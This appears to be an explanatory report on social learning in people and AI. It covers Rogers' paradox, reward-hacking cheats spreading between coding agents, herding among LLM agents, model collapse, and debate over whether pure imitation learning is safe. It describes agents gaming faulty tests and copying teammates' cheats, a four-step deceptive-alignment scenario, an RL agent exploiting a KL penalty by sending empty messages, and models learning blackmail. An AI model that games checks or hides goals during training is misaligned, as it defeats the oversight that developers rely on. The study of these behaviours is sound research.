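10 × 0.9 × (1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

| Share of copiers | Copier's points | Points for finding the route |
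|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9 | 8 |
| 56% | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 8 |

When copiers are rare, they nearly always copy a robot that checked the route yesterday, but when almost everyone copies, the route may be many days out of date. If robots switch to whichever method scores higher, copying spreads until 56% of them do it. Every robot then averages 8 points, the same as if nobody copied.

This result became known as Rogers' paradox because it seems to conflict with how much people gain from culture. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) found that, in simulations where individuals learn from their neighbours, copying can spread even when it lowers average fitness below that of a population without copiers. Rogers' copiers choose whom to copy at random and never test what they copy. Copying did far better in the computer tournament described earlier,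 where individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew.

The best-known reply is to copy first and test afterwards. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied individuals that learn for themselves only if copying is unsatisfactory. If every robot did this, the copied route would still work on 90% of days and earn 10 points. On the other days, the robot would notice the failure and lose 2 points finding a new route. The average would be 9.8 points if the robot loses no points by checking for failure.

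Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and typically beats learning alone. It can lose its advantage over learning alone if copying is very inaccurate or takes much more effort, or if the world changes very fast. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, however, found some conditions in which pure copying does better.

An agent that copies a teacher also needs to learn something it can use once the teacher has gone. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that spent ten rounds in a maze with an expert and then ten without. One learner steered towards the expert but built no map of the maze. After the expert left, it did worse than a similar learner that had been alone throughout. A learner that steered the same way but also built a map kept improving.

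### How cheating spreads between AI agents

AI agents working in teams can copy each other without further training, by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each in advance.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test checked for. Exploiting a grading flaw in this way is a form of *reward hacking*.

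Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, with the record still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it.

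After an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Other versions of Claude may behave differently. Vaid cites tests by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

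Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. Most agents copied a cheat that was labelled "rejected" in the record. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, but that an audit had then reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

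Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy the cheat. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and the cheat itself shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Both probably contribute, because changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, but a rejected cheat still showed them a working method.

The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat got a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The models' weights never changed, so the habit seems to depend mainly on what is in the conversation. It is still unknown whether the habit would last if developers trained a model on such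 conversations.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

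All the tasks in Vaid's experiments were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80% of the agents used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* provides some evidence from real use, describing agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced each other.

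### Herding without cheating

AI agents also follow each other when no rule is involved. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. The study used 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw 48 titles, read the lyrics of four songs and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had. In the "strong influence" condition, the list was also sorted by popularity.

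For each model, eight separate groups started from zero under each kind of influence, and different songs became hits in different groups. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents under strong influence predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. On average, the agents' choices moved four times as far from their independent choices as people's had in the original experiment, and nine times as far with counts alone.

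The human groups also tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Among the AI groups under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. Models designed to reason before answering herded less, and under strong influence GPT-5 herded almost as little as people did, but these models did not reliably correct themselves either. The comparison is rough because people listened to the songs and could choose how many to sample.

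Agents can talk each other out of a correct answer. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes seven agents that discussed a claim about whether spiders approach people. Four were right at first, and all seven were between 55% and 63% confident. Over three rounds, they kept repeating a plausible explanation that had little evidence behind it, and they agreed on the wrong answer. One agent went from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one.

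*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that peers can lead a model away from a right answer more easily than they can correct a wrong one. It also cites earlier findings that models change their answers more often when the majority is larger, when their peers seem confident, and when they are less sure themselves. Models' conformity also seems to depend on who their peers are, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which adapted Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. In Asch's experiment, people went along with the group on about 32% of the trials in which everyone else gave the same wrong answer.

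### Chains of copies

Models can also learn from each other over several generations, as developers train new models on text or images that older ones produced. *Model collapse* is a progressive loss of quality and variety over these generations. Subliminal learning, by contrast, can happen in a single generation and doesn't necessarily make the student worse.

When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare information tends to disappear first. Suppose 1% of delivery records describe a detour round a fire exit, and each model writes 100 records to train the next. The chance that none of them mentions the detour is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained only on records without the detour will probably never mention it, so later generations cannot recover it.

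Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list two sources of error besides limited samples: models that cannot fully represent the data, and imperfect training. They also warn that sampling at a low temperature removes rare outputs from the next training set. But a low temperature helped a chess model outplay the beginners it learned from, because their rare moves were mostly mistakes.

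The outcome depends greatly on whether generated data replace the original data or add to them. Suppose each model estimates the average delivery time from 100 deliveries, and individual times typically differ from the average by 2 minutes. The first estimate will typically be off by 2/√100 = 0.2 minutes. The first model then generates 100 delivery times around its estimate for the next model to learn from.

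- If these replace the old data, each generation adds a new error of 0.2 minutes. Independent errors add up in squares, so after 100 generations the typical error is 0.2 × √100 = 2 minutes.
- If they join the old data, the batch added in generation k makes up only 1/k of the total, so its new error counts only 1/k as much. The typical error never exceeds 0.2 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 0.26 minutes.

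In the second case, only 1% of the data are real after 100 generations, but the error hardly grows. This simple calculation assumes that the generated times always vary by the same amount, but *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that the variation provably shrinks towards zero when generated data replace everything.

Experiments and proofs suggest that models trained on generated data can avoid collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside real data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) shows that models estimating a bell curve can avoid it even as the share of real data falls towards zero. But accumulation is not always enough, because stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the training set grows,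 according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026).

Some results sound much more alarming. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Some use it only for a decline until the model is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for any model that does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data, which includes a model that stops improving.

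Adding fresh real data in each generation also helps, if there is enough of it. In a test in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the outputs drifted steadily away from the original pattern when 10% of each generation's data were real. With 50%, they spread out somewhat but kept their structure. Quality may decline first in languages with little written material, because their text is scarce in the data, as the rare delivery records were.

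### Ways to stop the spread

Independent checks are the best-supported remedy. A cascade rests on only a few agents' evidence, so a little public information can break it. In the 1992 model, with private evidence that is right 75% of the time, 81% of groups end up in a correct cascade. Making about 10 extra pieces of evidence public for every 1,000 agents raises that to 98%. Looking more closely also helps. Agents herded less when Hashemi and colleagues let them read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four.

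Warnings worked best on Vaid's agents before the system had accepted the cheat. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning in the team chat, and 2 after two. But when the record labelled the cheat "accepted", 82% still cheated after a warning. In the large networks, the rate of cheating after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

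As with the majority votes described earlier, varied sources help only if their errors are independent. If the first 11 robots at the junction choose without seeing each other, each is right only 70% of the time. Later robots, however, can follow a majority that is right about 92% of the time, compared with 84% in an ordinary queue. Letting the least expert agents go first also protects independence. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority for this reason. It is less clear whether mixing different AI models would help, since each of Hashemi and colleagues' groups used a single model. Making agents more stubborn can also keep them from learning from peers who are right. Hashemi and colleagues cite work by Hussain and Nielbo, who found this tradeoff in measures against conformity.

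Records of where data came from let developers keep real data and limit how much generated data they add. Xie and Hu describe watermarks that make generated data easier to filter out, and *SynthSentry* (2026) tries to detect such data in collections without labels. Existing work on how to weight the two kinds of data assumes that developers can separate them perfectly, which is rarely possible with text from the web. Telling an agent where guidance came from may do little by itself. When Vaid added a header saying that the team record described what teammates had done and was for information only, 80% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 86% without the header.

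## Is imitating humans a safe way to build advanced AI?

An imitator can inherit its teachers' faults, but it may also inherit their limits. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that one kind of advanced AI would probably not cause human extinction. They have in mind a pure imitator, which developers train only to predict what a person would do next, and which then does it. Their argument is short:

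1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained it would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well, so it will probably not do this.

The conclusion covers extinction only. A good imitation of a fraudster would still commit fraud.

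Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper answering six arguments that an imitator could still become dangerous. Some of the people who made these arguments aren't confident in them. According to Cohen and Hutter, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks his argument is only possibly correct for real systems, and the writer Gwern Branwen considers his scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

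### Could an imitator misunderstand its data?

People plan, so a system that imitates them well must learn something like planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that it might learn a slightly wrong version. People plan a limited distance ahead and stop when the result is good enough, but the system might learn to plan without those limits, because unlimited planning could be simpler to describe. It might then seize resources to make sure it achieves its goal.

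Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to explain all its data, and that no human has ever planned this way. Suppose the warehouse robot considers two explanations of a driver's behaviour: an ordinary driver, or a planner that will do anything to speed up deliveries. If the planner takes 20 fewer bits to describe, it starts out about a million times more probable. At each opportunity, the ordinary driver has a 10% chance of taking a tea break, and the planner has a 0.1% chance. After ten tea breaks in 100 opportunities, the ordinary explanation is about 8 billion times more probable than the planner.

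This reply works well for an imitator that has finished training on varied data. It applies less well to a partly trained one, which might have learned that people plan but not yet how limited their planning is. Krueger was also unsure how much the problem matters and noted that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless.

Branwen's argument comes from a short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). An AI reads about a fictional AI called Clippy that turns against people, notices that Clippy's situation resembles its own, and begins to act as Clippy would. Each of these actions makes it more confident that it is Clippy. The AI also learns from rewards, and it takes over the world to get more of them, so it is not a pure imitator. In Cohen and Hutter's version, an imitator comes to believe that its words belong to a story about a superintelligence, and continues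 the story to its end.

They answer that the words in the imitator's data came from people on Earth, so it has no reason to prefer the other explanation unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors can describe a fictional takeover but cannot write a plan that would work in the real world.

The point about ability is persuasive, but newer evidence suggests that stories about AI do affect how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful one:

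| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A pure predictor that is told it is an AI therefore seems to draw on text about AIs in its training data. Later training to follow instructions reduced the differences but did not remove them. The questions were multiple-choice, so they measured which action a model would pick, not whether it could carry out a harmful plan.

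Christiano's 2016 argument, the strangest of the six, concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs would simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, explains that such beings would have an incentive to influence the predictor. They could make their program output exactly the data the predictor has seen so far, so that the predictor relies on it, and then insert a false prediction at a crucial moment.

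Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would have to choose which important world to imitate. A program that picks from the same set of worlds without simulating any beings should be shorter and so get more weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument. The beings would care only about worlds with decision-makers, which makes it easier to find the right place to imitate. But they would also need a simple universe, enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes, and the former sceptic guesses that the problem does not arise in practice. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that no program can compute the ideal predictor, so it is unclear how the beings could work out what it would do. The dispute depends on program lengths that neither side has worked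 out, and the argument is a weak reason to fear a real neural network, which cannot consider every program.

### Could an imitator contain a planner with its own aims?

The other three arguments suppose that part of the imitator starts to pursue a goal.

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, needs goals to choose what to learn and which methods to use. Applied to imitation, the argument is that an AI can predict well only if some part of it directs its attention with the goal of accuracy. That part would try to get more computing power and more control over the world, because both help with almost any goal.

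Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner chooses actions by using a model of their effects. This planner's actions have only ever affected the calculation it is part of, which ends when the prediction is produced. A simple model in which its choices affect nothing else fits all its experience. Modeling how those choices alter a particular computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world, would require extra detail that has never improved a prediction.

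To plan, an imitator must work out what would happen if it chose differently. Predicting people may require it to understand Earth, including the computer it runs on, but a description of Earth covers only what actually happens. The imitator would also need a rule that connects each possible choice to the state of that computer.

The reply is strongest when the imitator trains on a fixed set of recordings, since gaining power cannot change recordings that already exist. It is weaker if developers keep retraining the imitator on new data that its own outputs have influenced, because a model that accounted for that influence could predict the data better.

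Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning about how to reach a goal must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept that the ability exists but deny that anything would use it to take over. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to have computers manufactured by sending certain emails, nothing happens until something sends the emails. The imitator uses the plan only to predict what the person would do. It also only has to simulate human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy.

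This seems right but incomplete. If developers connect the imitator to an email account, it will carry out the plans it predicts a person would make, but those are still a person's plans. For this to lead to a takeover, the planner would need a goal of its own and a way to act on it.

*Deceptive alignment* supplies both. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use this term for a learned planner that does well in training only as a means to some other goal. In an imitator, it would work like this:

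1. The network comes to contain a planner with a goal unrelated to imitation.
2. The planner realises that it is in training, and that poor imitation will lead to changes in its weights.
3. It imitates people well, so that training leaves its goal alone.
4. Once developers put the system to use, it stops imitating and pursues its goal.

Until the last step, its training score could be the same as an honest imitator's.

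Cohen and Hutter first question where the planner's beliefs would come from. Training favours whatever improves the present prediction, and a planner inside the network can do that without believing that the world continues after the next update, or that a future version of the network is "itself". This argument is less convincing for language models, whose training text includes many descriptions of how developers train and deploy them, although pure prediction gives a model little reason to act on that information.

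Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the planner could protect itself. To imitate well, the network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the planner only approves that part's answer, and "A rock could do that." Training keeps adjusting the weights to improve predictions, so it should gradually repurpose the planner's weights. The planner cannot steer these adjustments, because it can only approve the answer or spoil it. Similarly, a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music will lose its ability to recognise music if all its later training is on pictures.

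The pressure on the planner may be weak, though. Suppose its approval is a number g between 0 and 1, produced by the usual S-shaped function, and the network multiplies its answer by g. The adjustment that reaches the planner's weights through g is proportional to g × (1 − g). This is 0.09 when g is 0.9 but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999, so a planner that always approves firmly might last a long time. Cohen and Hutter say that this part of their case is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built. The better reason for doubt is that pure imitation would not reward the network for building such a planner in the first place.

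Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper, largely agrees about pure prediction. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues write that, of the approaches they know of that might be both safe and competitive, prediction is the one where hidden goals are easiest to prevent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger puts the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%. The estimate was 5–10% two years earlier, and Hubinger lowered it because much larger models have continued to behave as predictors. The new figure is still high for a catastrophe, but well below the 20–25% that Hubinger had given for reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world.

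### Is human behaviour safe enough to copy?

An imitator could work exactly as intended and still be dangerous if human behaviour is a poor standard of safety. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, a commenter named Matthew accepts the conclusion but rejects the reason for it. He argues that no human has taken over the world because no human has been able to, so we can't infer from this what people would do with that ability. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance.

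A defender of the paper replies that most people lose interest in risky gains once they are comfortable and acquire power gradually, and that a good imitator would do the same. Someone who wants admiration also has no reason to kill everyone who could admire them. These are reasonable guesses about typical people, but they make the argument depend more on psychology than on history.

The safety of imitation may also depend more on rare, dangerous people than on typical ones. Suppose one person in 1,000 would do enormous harm if they could, and a developer runs 1,000 imitators, each modelled on a person chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is modelled on such a person is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing whom to imitate, but demonstrators' ordinary conduct may not reveal what they would do with great power.

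An AI that imitates a human could work a hundred times faster than everyone else or run as a million identical copies, which no human has ever been able to do. Each copy could behave just as the person it imitates would in an office, while the group had powers that no person has held. The copies would also tend to share the same faults, so they would keep each other in check less well than a million different people would. This is a problem for the defender, who expects many imitators to check each other as people do.

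Imitation is also least reliable in situations that no demonstrator has faced, such as discovering that one is a copy on a server. Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. If people never take some disastrous action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, its average loss rises by only about 0.000001. But a million copies that each made 1,000 decisions a day would take the action about 1,000 times a day. Such errors are a stronger reason to worry about accidents than about extinction, because a takeover would need a long series of coordinated actions, which random copying errors are very unlikely to produce.

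The remaining objection is that a safe imitator may be too weak to matter. Matthew thinks imitators are safe mainly because they will not become very powerful, and warns that weakness is a poor basis for safety in the long term. A safe imitator will not stop a company that can build something more capable by other means. Developers could make imitators stronger by running them faster, in larger numbers or for longer without supervision. But the case for their safety rests on their resemblance to humans, and each of these changes takes them further from anything a human has done.

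### Why the argument does not cover today's systems

Current language models first learn to imitate human text, but developers then train them by reinforcement learning to get high scores. Cohen and Hutter exclude such systems from their conclusion. They think agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible pose a real extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat these agents differently from imitators.

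Current problems with AI also seem to come more from the training that follows imitation. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes them mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning, especially in the grading of tasks that are hard to check, rather than to coherent hidden goals. Imitation alone can still pass on harmful behaviour. For example, student models learned to blackmail from a teacher model's answers.

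Developers commonly try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalising the agent for moving away from the model it started as, the *base model*. The agent maximises

reward − β × KL(agent ‖ base model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in on-policy distillation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the base model gives an action a probability of one in a billion, an agent that takes it for certain pays a penalty of log(1,000,000,000), or about 20.7 units, known as *nats*. If the base model gives it no probability at all, the penalty is infinite.

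Penalizing an agent for diverging from the base model would be excellent protection if the base model were a perfect copy of a trusted person. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it can fail when the base model is only a good predictor of that person. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the predictor is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. This mistake adds only about 0.01 nats to the predictor's loss. An agent that also takes the action 1% of the time incurs no penalty because it matches the base model exactly, even though its divergence from the real person is infinite.

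### How an agent can exploit the predictor's doubt

The main theorem concerns a Bayesian predictor that, like the one in Christiano's argument, considers every program and favours short ones. Suppose it has learned from recordings of a warehouse driver, none of which include snow in the loading dock. Two explanations fit the recordings equally well: "act like this driver", and "act like this driver until it snows in the loading dock, then do whatever earns the most reward". If the extra instructions in the second explanation take Δ bits, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

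An agent that starts maximising reward when the snow arrives therefore incurs a total penalty of at most Δ × log 2 nats, however long it continues. If Δ were 200 bits, the limit would be about 139 nats. Spread over 100,000 actions, that is about 0.0014 nats per action, so a penalty set for each action would have little effect.

More recordings help surprisingly little, because they only rule out a switch at events that have already happened, and new events that are simple to describe keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly as data accumulate. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite huge datasets.

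Cohen and colleagues assume that maximising reward is harmful when an agent could get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it. The theorem does not show this. Because the ideal predictor is impossible to build, they looked for the same weakness in a real one.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and it could depart from Mixtral's behaviour by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats in each conversation.

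The agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the scoring program rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Conversations had a fixed length, so shorter exchanges left room for more replies and earned more in total. With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent also removed blank lines to fit in more replies. It used most of its allowance on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral predicted more empty messages, so the agent could keep sending them while using almost no more of its allowance.

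An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model, Mixtral, does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent as the agent did, so the agent probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. GPT-3.5 rated the unmodified model's conversations above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

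The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that a predictor fails to rule out. It was a small test, with six successful training runs and a reward that was easy to game. It also did not test the theorem's claim that maximising reward is itself simple to describe, because silence was just a simple behaviour that happened to earn a high reward.

### A stricter imitator and what it costs

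Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which asks for help when it is unsure. An ordinary Bayesian predictor averages over its explanations, so an action keeps some probability if any explanation allows it. The cautious imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns it. If one of those explanations rules an action out, no agent with a finite allowance for departing from the imitator can take it.

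If the imitator is never more likely than the person to take an action, limiting how far the agent diverges from the imitator also limits how far it diverges from the person. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator at a useful scale. Training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all leave out the same explanation. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

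The method limits ability too, because it rules out brilliant unfamiliar actions along with harmful ones. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that imitation is more limited than reward, because anyone who can judge rewards in a new situation can probably also say what normal behaviour would look like there. Another replied that people can judge results further from their experience than they can judge methods. Someone might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps they would never take themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach would hold back the most capable systems, and aim for AI that is somewhat better than people and does not cause a catastrophe.
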